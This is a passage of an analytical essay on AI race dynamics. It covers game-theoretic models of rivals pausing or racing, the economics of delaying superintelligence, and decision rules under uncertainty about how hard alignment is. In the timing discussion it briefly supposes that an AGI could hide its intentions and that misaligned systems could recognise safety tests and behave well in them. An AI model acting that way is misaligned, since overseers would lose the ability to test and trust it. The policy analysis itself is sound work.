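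The payoff of 0 for mutual restraint is also right only if restraint is perfectly safe, but the plans in the last section leave a substantial risk. If restraint leaves a risk *r*, a government does best to match its rival's restraint when (*q* − *r*)*D* is greater than (1 − *q*)*W*. With Greenblatt's estimates of 45% for racing and 19% for a slowdown, a catastrophe has to be at least 2.1 times as bad as winning is good. With Lifland's 75% and 28%, it has to be only about half as bad as winning is good. A government that believed either pair of estimates could easily prefer to slow down if its rival did too.

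### A frontrunner and a laggard

Rivals are rarely evenly matched. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that each either pause or race. In the model, a state that pauses can still win, and its AI is then certain to be safe. Racing makes a state more likely to win but gives its AI a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys.

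A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe costs both states *C*. A safe defeat is worth 1 − *v*, where *v* is the winner's advantage. Let *ℓ* be a state's chance of losing if both make the same choice, *s* the safety of racing (0.85), and *b* the boost from racing. Each state then has two thresholds:

- If the rival pauses, pausing is best when *C* ≥ *v*(1 − e^(−*b*))*ℓ*/(1 − *s*) − 1.
- If the rival races, pausing is best when *C* ≥ *sv*(e^*b* − 1)*ℓ*/(1 − *s*) − 1.

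The boost is (1 − *s*)/*σ*, where *σ* stands for technological uncertainty. One state always wins in Roussel and colleagues' equations, so *σ* works more like luck in who reaches superintelligence first, though they describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

The thresholds produce four "worlds". In Preemption, the only stable outcome is for both rivals to race. In Trust, as in the stag hunt, there are two stable outcomes, one where both race and one where both pause. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. In Safe Harmony, the only stable outcome is for both to pause.

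The table applies their formulas to a race in which the winner takes everything and luck matters little (*v* = 1, *σ* = 0.1). The frontrunner in the last column is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time if both states make the same choice.

| Cost of catastrophe, *C* | Level race | Frontrunner well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.4 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 1.4 to 1.6 | Preemption | Subversion |
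| 1.6 to 3.6 | Trust | Subversion |
| 3.6 to 8.9 | Trust | Safe Harmony |
| Above 8.9 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

A lead makes the frontrunner more willing to pause, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard becomes less willing to pause, because its best chance of winning is to race while the frontrunner waits. A large lead is therefore dangerous at moderate values of *C*, but at higher values it removes the need for the rivals to trust each other.

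The philosopher's example, in which a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, corresponds to a *C* of 4. With that value, both models imply that restraint is stable in a level race with a 15% risk if each side trusts the other.

States are more willing to pause when luck plays a larger part in the race. In a level race, the severity of misalignment must reach 8.9 before a state would pause even against a racing rival. Doubling *σ*, which measures luck, lowers that threshold to 2.2. Reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 instead lowers it to 5.9.

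Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium may be closer than people assume, because experts, the public and governments increasingly worry about losing control. Their evidence includes open letters, polls and the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. This evidence suggests that many people's estimates of *C* are rising, but it doesn't show where any government stands relative to the thresholds.

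### RAND's two speeds

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models two countries that choose between a baseline speed and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Neither has the option to pause. They choose once, at the same time, with the same information and stakes. The prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks, and exactly one country will build it.

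The first country to build AGI gets a payoff of *A* and the other gets *B*. A country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance *x* of being first, which is less than 50%. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss *c*, which covers misuse and war as well as misalignment.

When the rival stays at the baseline, accelerating brings an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and a loss of *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than *c*, and a coordination game like the stag hunt if it is smaller. Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 30%. The gain is 16, so both countries accelerate if *c* is 10, but they can stably remain at the baseline if *c* is 25.

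In a second version, the race lasts for many rounds and the countries also earn money from ordinary AI along the way. AGI fails to arrive in each round with probability *p*. If each country commits to one speed until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*

Here *C* is a country's income per round when both stay at the baseline, and *F* is its income when it accelerates alone. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation is easier while AGI is far off. But this conclusion holds only if restraint earns at least as much in the meantime, and companies usually earn more by releasing better models sooner. If accelerating alone earned just 1 more per round and *p* were 90%, *c* would have to exceed 25 instead of 16. Ordinary profits could then keep a race going even when the danger of AGI would otherwise be enough to stop it.

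If countries can react to each other, they may also hold back for fear that breaking the agreement would make the rival accelerate permanently. That threat works only if the rival would notice the breach. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) presents a newer RAND model that adds sabotage. In a single round of the model, both countries sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the most growth. Adding cumulative risks such as misalignment could make cooperation possible.

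### When a worse catastrophe deters nobody

In these models, enough fear of catastrophe makes restraint possible. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way, the size of the catastrophe makes no difference.

Suppose an aligned AGI is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the loser, deploying an AGI costs 1, and either side's AGI has an 80% chance of being aligned. If each side loses 100 in a catastrophe, deploying first is worth 8 − 20 − 1 = −13, while letting the rival deploy is worth −20. If each side loses 1,000, the figures are −193 and −200. Deploying first is better by 7 in both cases, because each side suffers the catastrophe whoever causes it. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which both sides race towards an expected loss. This region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

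This is consistent with the other models. The philosopher's table has the same feature in its right-hand column, where the rival is already racing. Tan differs by treating the rival's acceleration as given, and says that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before the race starts. The dispute is therefore over whether both sides can still stop together. If they can, the relevant comparison is with 0 rather than −20, and the size of the catastrophe matters again.

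Tan's remedies include sharing the prize and making developers liable for unsafe deployment. In his model, developers have no reason to be first if the loser gets half the prize. Roussel and colleagues and the RAND team also find that a smaller gap between winning and losing makes restraint easier, so this may be the most dependable result from these models.

### Disagreement, prizes and cheating

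Most of these models assume that the two sides agree about the risk. But suppose that, in the philosopher's example, the US estimates the risk at 20% and China estimates it at 5%. China will race whatever the US does, so the best response for the US is to race too, even though its estimate is well above its own threshold. An agreement therefore depends on the less worried side. Expert estimates vary widely, so the two sides are likely to disagree about the risk.

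Rivals may also disagree about whose AI is safer. Tan adds a "saviour premium", the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by how much more likely a developer thinks its own AI is to be aligned than its rival's. If a developer in his example thought its own AI had an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's 70%, a catastrophe with a loss of 100 would raise the advantage of deploying first from 7 to 17. The developers most afraid of catastrophe would then have the strongest reason to race. Tan cites the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have all justified competing partly by their own approach to safety.

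Decision-makers within a state also have interests of their own. Roussel and colleagues note that an American government has to win elections every four years, which may favour policies that are bad for the country in the long run. Company leaders stand to gain profit, prestige and perhaps longer life. A government could override them, but Huamani and Chan report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that the White House supports rapid progress because it doesn't want to lose its edge over China.

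The models also assume that the winner gains a great deal if its AI is aligned. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country safely attack a nuclear-armed rival. Nobody could test a disarming first strike in the real world, and the defender could use decoys or disconnect its systems from networks. If he is right, losing the race is less dangerous than many governments fear.

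A milder defeat makes restraint less of a gamble. If losing were only a fifth as bad as winning is good, the trust needed in the philosopher's example would fall from 44% to 32% at a 20% risk. But with a defeat this mild, both sides would prefer a race to mutual restraint at risks below about 4%, so neither would want a treaty.

However, governments may act on the gains they imagine AGI would bring. Karl Mueller warns in the same collection that beliefs about AGI can destabilise relations even if they are false. Grace (2026) questions the belief in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, arguing that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish developer.

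Finally, an agreement needs some way to detect cheating. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in that collection, think AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because civilian and military systems look alike and checking them could expose secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel and mark military systems so that others can recognise them. Their plan might help with weapons, but it would do little against a secret attempt to train a superintelligence, which could look like civilian research until the end. The slowdown plans propose counting chips and inspecting data centres, which would address that danger more directly.

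Inspection could also increase the danger if an agreement later collapsed, because both sides might have learned from inspectors' reports exactly how close the race was. Armstrong and colleagues found that rivals who know each other's capabilities may take more risks. This is a reason to verify compliance while revealing as little as possible about how good each side's models are.

### Holding back alone

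The models differ most about what happens when one side holds back and the other doesn't. In the philosopher's model, RAND's and Tan's, a side never gains by holding back alone, because the danger stays just as large. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that knows how far ahead it is takes more precautions as its lead grows. Roussel and colleagues also find that a frontrunner may gain by pausing. In the last column of their table, a frontrunner that paused while the laggard raced would still win 62% of the time, and its pause would cut the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 6%. In a level race, a state that paused alone would win only 18% of the time, and the risk would fall only to 12%.

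RAND's result depends on the assumption that both countries bear the full cost *c* whenever either accelerates, even if the careful country builds AGI first. This makes sense for a war provoked by the race, but less sense for misalignment. If the cost arose only when the accelerating country won, holding back alone would be the better choice in the earlier example once *c* exceeded 53.

The philosopher's result also changes if a misaligned AI can cause a catastrophe after losing the race. In the extreme case, every misaligned AI causes one. If the two sides' AIs are also misaligned independently of each other, racing against a racing rival adds a second chance of catastrophe, and holding back alone is better whenever *q* is above *W*/*D*, or 11% in the example. That is barely higher than the 10% needed for mutual restraint, so the case against holding back alone depends heavily on the assumption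 that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe.

Companies face the same choice. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training if its models became so capable that it could not be certain they were safe. An executive said such commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) announced the new policy in February. In it, Anthropic cites a collective action problem, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards.

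This argument is reasonable for a company that would quickly fall behind, but weaker for one with a long lead. It also assumes that a pause would not persuade anyone else to slow down. Every developer that thinks it is the most careful can use the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

On September 12, the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Huamani and Chan note that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that the companies' proposals rely on others doing the same. A company in a stag hunt loses nothing by promising to slow down if its rivals do. But a company that planned to race would also want its rivals to slow down, so it has a reason to make the same promise.

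## What delay costs

Slowing down has a downside even if every rival slows down too. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). That is about 62 million a year. If an aligned superintelligence could prevent nearly all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in up to 62 million additional deaths.

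Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million people in expectation. A year's delay therefore saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 points. The decade of delay in *AI 2040* would have to lower it by about 8 points. Greenblatt estimates that takeover risk is 26 points lower under that plan than under racing, and Lifland estimates that it is 47 points lower. If a takeover would kill half of humanity on average, as Greenblatt estimates, those reductions save as many lives as lowering extinction risk by 13 and 23 points, both well above 8.

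### Launching now or never

Bostrom's earlier case for reducing existential risk rested mostly on future generations. In the new paper, he counts only people alive today. He compares humanity to a patient who will die of heart disease without risky surgery. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play that game is safe.

His simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence at once or never. If *p* is the chance that launching kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when

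(1 − *p*) × life expectancy with superintelligence > life expectancy without it

Without superintelligence, people have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. Launching is then better if *p* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%.

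The acceptable risk is so high because successful superintelligence would multiply people's remaining life expectancy by 35. If it raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the acceptable risk would be 33%. If it also made each year of life twice as good, the acceptable risk would be 67%.

### When a delay of years is best

In a second model, people can also launch later. Safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year, but 1 in 40 people die each year while they wait.

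Suppose the risk that the launch fails is 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year. Waiting the first year removes 5 percentage points of risk. A person also has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, but they would lose a long life only in the half of cases where the launch would have worked, so the loss is about 1.25 points. Waiting is clearly better. If the risk were 5%, waiting a year would remove only half a point of risk and the loss would be about 2.4 points, so waiting would be worse.

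In general, it is best to keep waiting as long as

*p* > (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*)

Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *k* is the rate at which the risk falls. When the risk falls by a tenth each year, the threshold is about 19%. A risk that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years to fall that far. The table gives the best delay for other cases.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
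|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best delay is longest when the risk is high and safety progress is moderate, because a long wait is unnecessary if progress is fast and often pointless if it is very slow.

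Bostrom also expects safety progress to be fastest just after AGI first exists, because researchers can then study the real system and get its help. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, then 25% for a year, and then more slowly. If the risk today is 50%, the best pause between building AGI and deploying it is 1.3 years. If people could also choose when to build AGI, they should build it immediately and then pause for the same 1.3 years.

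That advice works only if somebody can stop at the end. Bostrom himself says the leading developer is currently a few months ahead, so a race to AGI could use up the time meant for the pause. He also assumes the burst of progress. If the first AGI can hide its intentions, access to the real system will help researchers less than he expects.

In another version, nobody knows a system's true risk, but researchers run tests that the system fails with a probability equal to that risk. In the same five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. The benefit would be smaller if misaligned systems recognised the tests and behaved well in them.

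### Objections to the timing model

The constant death rate of 1 in 40 overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number, because most people alive today will die decades from now. With the real death rate of about 0.8%, people should wait until the risk is about 6%, not 19%. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the wait would be nearly 20 years instead of 9.4. The best delay would be somewhat shorter, since the death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged.

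The results also depend heavily on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the best delay in the same example would again be nearly 20 years, even at the exaggerated death rate. Impatience also lowers the acceptable risk. Someone who values each year of life 3% less than the one before would count 1,400 expected years as about 33 and 40 expected years as about 18, so the acceptable risk in the choice between now and never would fall from 97% to 44%.

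Never launching is also the wrong comparison, because proposals for a slowdown would delay superintelligence, and even a shutdown is usually meant to last until AI is judged safe. A 95% risk is low enough to justify launching now rather than never, but if that risk falls by a tenth each year, the timing model's best choice is to wait 15.5 years. The 97% figure is therefore of little help in deciding whether to launch now.

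The model also leaves out people who don't exist yet. In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objects that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Another points out that ordinary people want things that a count of life-years misses, such as the world's survival. Bostrom replies that he doesn't endorse the model as a complete view, but that concern for existing people could be one part of a better one. This defence is reasonable, since governments do care mainly about people who are alive, but it means the model can't settle the question for anyone who gives future generations much weight.

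The best delay differs even among people alive today. In the example with a 9.4-year delay, someone with a 10% chance of dying each year should want to wait only about four months. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off shortens the best delay, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. Young people have reason to wait longer, though many would accept more risk to save their parents, and many grandparents would accept less for their grandchildren's sake.

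In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. The paper says that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Many of its results favour waiting for years, though its slogan and its 97% figure are easier to remember than its tables.

### Other dangers while waiting

An aligned superintelligence might also prevent wars, engineered pandemics and other catastrophes, so a longer wait means longer exposure to them. Even people who care mainly about the long run therefore have a reason not to wait forever. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs this exposure against the one-time risk of launching. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of a safe launch rises proportionally faster than the chance of surviving the other dangers until then falls.

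Suppose those dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year (an invented figure). If the risk from AI shrinks by 10% each year, it is best to wait and launch when it reaches about 1%. If it shrinks by only 2% each year, the best point to launch is about 5%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. The model also implies that selfish developers should accept more risk than is best for humanity.

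AI systems short of AGI could make the wait itself more dangerous. Bostrom mentions that they could help people make bioweapons or provoke a major war. In the five-year scenario with a 20% risk today, the best pause would fall from nine months to less than four if the death rate doubled once AGI was possible. But people could reasonably wait much longer if they expected treatments for ageing to arrive without AGI.

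### How a pause can fail

A pause can also fail to buy any safety. Bostrom lists many ways this could happen, including the following:

- It comes too early, achieves little, and makes people less willing to pause when it would help.
- Development continues in less careful companies or states, in secret programmes, or in the military under an exemption for national security.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI advances explosively when the pause ends.
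- Regulators write bad rules, and companies do paperwork instead of safety research.
- The campaign for a pause draws attention to AI's strategic importance and intensifies the race, or provokes the industry into sidelining safety researchers.
- Governments build a powerful system of control to enforce the pause, which makes the world more totalitarian, or a temporary pause becomes a permanent ban.

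How a pause is likely to fail depends on who pauses. If the leading company pauses, it needs no new bureaucracy, and the pause ends automatically when a rival catches up. A moratorium by one government can last longer, but it is more likely to push work into the military. A verified international ban could prevent that, but it would be the hardest to end because development could not continue in any country. Bostrom is more hopeful about the US and China agreeing to suspend large training runs temporarily if neither is ahead when dangerous systems are about to appear.

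These failures can't simply be added together. A pause that is widely evaded is unlikely to become a permanent worldwide ban, and several items on the list are reasons a pause might not happen rather than harms it would cause. Some estimates also include these failures already. Kokotajlo's 15% chance of catastrophe under Plan A, for example, allows for the agreement collapsing, so subtracting for a collapse again would count it twice.

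A pause can be worthwhile even if it might backfire. Suppose it would lower the risk by 26 percentage points if it held, the difference between Greenblatt's estimates for racing and for Plan A, and raise the risk by 15 points if it handed the lead to a careless developer. The pause would then lower the risk on average if it had more than a 37% chance of holding. A pause without inspections might be less likely to hold than that.

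### How much risk faster growth is worth

Waiting also costs income. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction society should accept for faster economic growth. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate *g* while it runs and carries a yearly risk δ of killing everyone. Running it for longer is worthwhile as long as

δ × *v*(*c*) ≤ *g*

Here *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life to someone with consumption *c*, measured in years of that consumption. For the average American it is about 6, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000.

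As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose by dying, so *v* rises. How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, but when γ is 2, the welfare people can get from consumption has an upper limit.

Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk. Society should then run it until *v* reaches *g*/δ, which is 10. If γ is 1, this takes 40 years, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold and the total risk is 33%. If γ is 2, it takes 4.5 years, consumption grows by 57%, and the total risk is 4%. At a yearly risk of 2%, society should stop immediately in both cases, because *g*/δ is 5 and *v* is already 6.

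Jones also models a one-time gamble in which AI either kills everyone at the start or works safely from then on. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| What AI brings if it works | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth a year and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

If γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. Halving the death rate justifies a much larger risk because longer lives don't lose value the way extra consumption does. A model of income can therefore support caution while a model of lifespan supports speed.

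Giving the distant future more weight can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. If AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, and γ is 2, the added weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises it from 30% to 91%. The 91% is partly due to assuming a fixed birth rate, which means that fewer deaths make the population grow faster permanently. In an example with a fixed number of births each year, Jones finds that doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50%.

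The model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, although many would consider extinction much worse. It also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds pauses for safety work, and after a correction to its code in August 2025, pausing was best in some cases.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

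Society could also develop AI and spend more on making it safe. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) notes that American agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of GDP.

His main example has a 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%.

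Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different inputs. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly those where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. These figures exclude future generations. Adding one future generation as large as the present population would raise the 15.8% to 29.5%.

The best amount to spend depends heavily on how effective the spending is, which is a guess. In the main example, the best amount would be zero if spending were a fifth as effective. The same is true of a slowdown, which gives up income for safety. Losing several percent of GDP a year could be worthwhile if the extra time produced useful research, but not if the time was wasted.

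### A model in which aligned AI can still go wrong

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a more cautious conclusion. They consider AI that can do all economically valuable work, and count two routes to doom, meaning extinction or permanent disempowerment:

p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

Such AI arrives with probability *p*₁ and takes over the important decisions with probability *p*₂. It is misaligned from the start with probability *p*₃. If it starts out aligned, there is a probability *p*₄ that nobody can correct its goals when they later turn out to be wrong, for instance because rapid growth has side effects that nobody foresaw. If the first two events are certain and *p*₃ and *p*₄ are each 20%, p(doom) is 36%. Jones's single gamble would include only the 20% from *p*₃.

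Growiec and Prettner find that someone choosing on humanity's behalf would spend heavily to reduce the risk, and would often prefer not to develop such AI at all if the risk could not be eliminated. That preference reverses only if there is no upper limit to how good consumption can make life, as when γ is 1 in Jones's model. Even then, heavy spending on safety is worthwhile.

In their main set-up, however, people benefit from AI only through higher consumption. Including longer lives raised the acceptable risk in Jones's model from 4.9% to 29%, so including them here might also weaken the case for never developing AI.

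### What separates speed from caution

Speed generally looks better in models where AI would greatly lengthen the lives of people now alive and the welfare of those people is the main concern. Models favour caution when the benefit of AI is mostly extra consumption, which soon adds less value, or when they include the generations that extinction would prevent. Neither set of assumptions is obviously right. A superintelligence that could take over the world could probably also make great progress against ageing, but it is a much stronger assumption that it could cure ageing completely.

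Someone who accepts the 1,400-year figure can still favour a long delay, because each year of delay only has to reduce the risk by more than the share of people who die that year. At the real death rate, that is less than one percentage point. Bostrom and the supporters of a ten-year slowdown could therefore share the same values and disagree only about how much safer AI becomes with each year of waiting, whether those years are more useful before or after AGI exists, and whether anyone can enforce a pause.

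## Choosing a strategy without knowing how hard alignment is

How much each year of waiting helps depends largely on how hard alignment is, and tests on current models do not settle that question. Some governance researchers have therefore worked out which of three strategies would be best at each level of difficulty, and for different lengths of time before AI can replace a remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task.

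In cooperative development, several companies keep building AI under national and international rules and use their systems to develop defences before dangerous AI spreads. In strategic advantage, the US and its allies take state control of their AI labs and try to get ahead of everyone else. A global moratorium slows or halts development above a certain capability level, so it covers both the international slowdown and the shutdown.

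| Time left | Easy (current methods are enough) | Moderate (experimental methods are enough) | Very hard (needs new approaches, or impossible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Strategic advantage | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Moratorium |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development or strategic advantage | Moratorium |
| Over 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |

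If alignment is easy, many developers can build trustworthy AIs, and the main danger is misuse. Cooperation handles misuse well if there is time to build defences. If there isn't, a single state project can at least restrict access. At moderate difficulty, such a project can also spend more on alignment than regulators could force competing companies to spend. If alignment is very hard, the researchers call development a "suicide race". It doesn't matter who wins, because nobody can control the result.

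They make an exception for extremely short timelines, where a moratorium looks attractive even if alignment is easy, because society would have no time to prepare for misuse. Their example was 2027, the year in which Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to be able to replace human AI researchers. If that forecast is roughly right, the two lower rows of the table no longer matter.

The table assumes that every strategy is feasible and that people know how hard alignment is. A reader objected that nobody knows this, and that even a modest chance that alignment is hard favours a moratorium, because misalignment would be much worse than delay. The reader made an exception for moratoriums that would probably prevent friendly AI forever.

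The researchers replied that each cell describes the best choice given certainty, and agreed that a moratorium would do better once people allow for uncertainty. But they argued that a failed moratorium could be as bad as misalignment under any other strategy. Careful developers would lose a lead they could have used to build defences, and a reckless developer might get ahead. If alignment is feasible, they consider a half-successful moratorium the worst outcome.

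### Putting numbers on the disagreement

Whether a modest chance is enough depends on how much would be lost under each strategy in each case. The losses in this table are invented scores out of 100, and they cover both the harm from delay and the damage from misaligned AI.

| Strategy | Loss if alignment is easy | Loss if alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 5 | 80 |
| National lead | 8 | 50 |
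| International slowdown | 20 | 38 |

If *p* is the chance that alignment is hard, the expected losses are:

- Racing: 5 + 75*p*
- National lead: 8 + 42*p*
- International slowdown: 20 + 18*p*

Racing is best when *p*, the probability that alignment is hard, is below 9%. The national lead is best between 9% and 50%, and the slowdown is best above 50%.

The reader's conclusion would follow if the numbers were different. If the slowdown lost only 10 when alignment is easy and 25 when it is hard, it would be the best choice whenever *p* was above about 8%. So someone who thinks a slowdown does little harm and achieves a lot should support it even if they are fairly optimistic about alignment.

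The researchers' reply can matter just as much. Suppose the original figures describe a slowdown that holds, but there is a one in five chance that it collapses. If alignment is hard, a collapse leads to the same loss of 80 as racing. The slowdown is then better than the national lead only if *p* is above 77%. If the chance of collapse is above 29%, the national lead is better however likely hard alignment is. (A national lead can fail too, for instance by provoking a war, and a fair comparison would include that.)

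### Rules that don't need a probability

Many people doubt that anyone can put a meaningful number on *p*. Economists speak of Knightian uncertainty when people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them, and *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* mentions AI as a possible case. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) argues that governance can't rest on probabilistic risk assessment alone. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, and these rules lead to different choices in the invented table.

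The worst-case rule, or maximin, is to choose the strategy whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst losses are 80 for racing, 50 for the national lead and 38 for the slowdown, so the slowdown wins. The main objection is that the rule ignores how likely the worst case is. People who followed it would choose the slowdown even if the chance of hard alignment were one in a million and the slowdown would almost certainly lose them 15 points more than racing.

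Another rule, minimax regret, is to choose the strategy whose largest possible regret is smallest. A strategy's regret is how much worse its outcome is than that of the strategy that would have been best in hindsight.

| Strategy | Regret if easy | Regret if hard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0 | 42 | 42 |
| National lead | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| International slowdown | 15 | 0 | 15 |

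This time the national lead wins, because it is never very far from the best choice. But adding an option that the rule rejects can change the result, which seems odd. Suppose a shutdown would lose 45 if alignment is easy and 20 if it is hard. Its largest regret is 40, so the rule rejects it. Including it still raises the largest regret of the national lead to 30 and that of the slowdown to only 18, so the slowdown now wins.

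Regret also depends on which mistakes people count. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the possible errors in deciding whether to sign a treaty that halts AI development. The largest regret on that list comes from wrongly refusing to sign, which risks human extinction. A country that signs when it shouldn't gives up medical, scientific and economic benefits, and may fall behind countries that don't comply.

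*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* applies the same rule and concludes against pausing. In its analysis, the worst regret from pausing is permanent subordination to a rival that cheated, while the worst regret from breaking the agreement is a limited penalty for getting caught. Someone who thinks breaking the agreement could also end in extinction would assign it a much larger regret, and the rule could then favor pausing.

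People could also use the Hurwicz rule, which gives the worst outcome a weight that reflects how pessimistic they are and the best outcome the remaining weight. With only two cases, this gives the same answer as choosing a value for *p*, except that the number comes from temperament instead of evidence. Or they could treat all cases as equally likely. The national lead and the slowdown then tie, with an expected loss of 29 each. But the answer then depends on how finely people divide the cases, which it shouldn't. If someone divides hard alignment into "moderate" and "very hard", hard alignment gets two-thirds of the probability and the slowdown wins.

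### When the probability lies in a range

Most people have some idea of how large *p* is. Suppose they agree that it is between 20% and 60%. Racing is never the best choice in that range, so they can reject it without agreeing on an exact value. The national lead is best up to 50% and the slowdown is best above that, so they would still have to choose between those two.

Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, compare several rules for choosing with a range of probabilities:

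- The Liberal rule allows any option that is best for at least one probability in the range. That permits both the national lead and the slowdown. The objection is that an option may be permissible because of one extreme probability, even if it does badly everywhere else.
- The Conservative rule allows only options that are best for every probability in the range. Here, no option passes.
- A worst-case rule for ranges compares the highest expected loss of each option. At 60%, the slowdown loses 30.8 and the national lead 33.2, so the slowdown wins. But only the end of the range matters. If people lowered the upper limit from 60% to 45%, the national lead would win.
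- The domain criterion favours the option that is best over the largest part of the range. The national lead is best over three-quarters of it.

The domain criterion treats every part of the range as equally important, so it only seems to avoid choosing a single probability. Anyone who considers every value between 20% and 60% equally likely already has a probability for hard alignment, which is the average, 40%. They could use that directly and would still choose the national lead.

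These rules mostly shift the disagreement from the probability to something else, such as the limits of the range or the list of options. This can still help, because two people who can't agree whether *p* is 25% or 55% might agree that it isn't 5%.

### Testing strategies in many possible futures

Besides not knowing how hard alignment is, nobody knows how much time is left, whether rivals would keep an agreement, or how clear the warning signs would be. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a method for such problems called robust decision making. Lempert's *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (2019) describes how analysts use computers to stress-test strategies in a huge number of plausible futures instead of trying to make better predictions. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) reports that planners already use the method for water resources,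 energy and coastal resilience.

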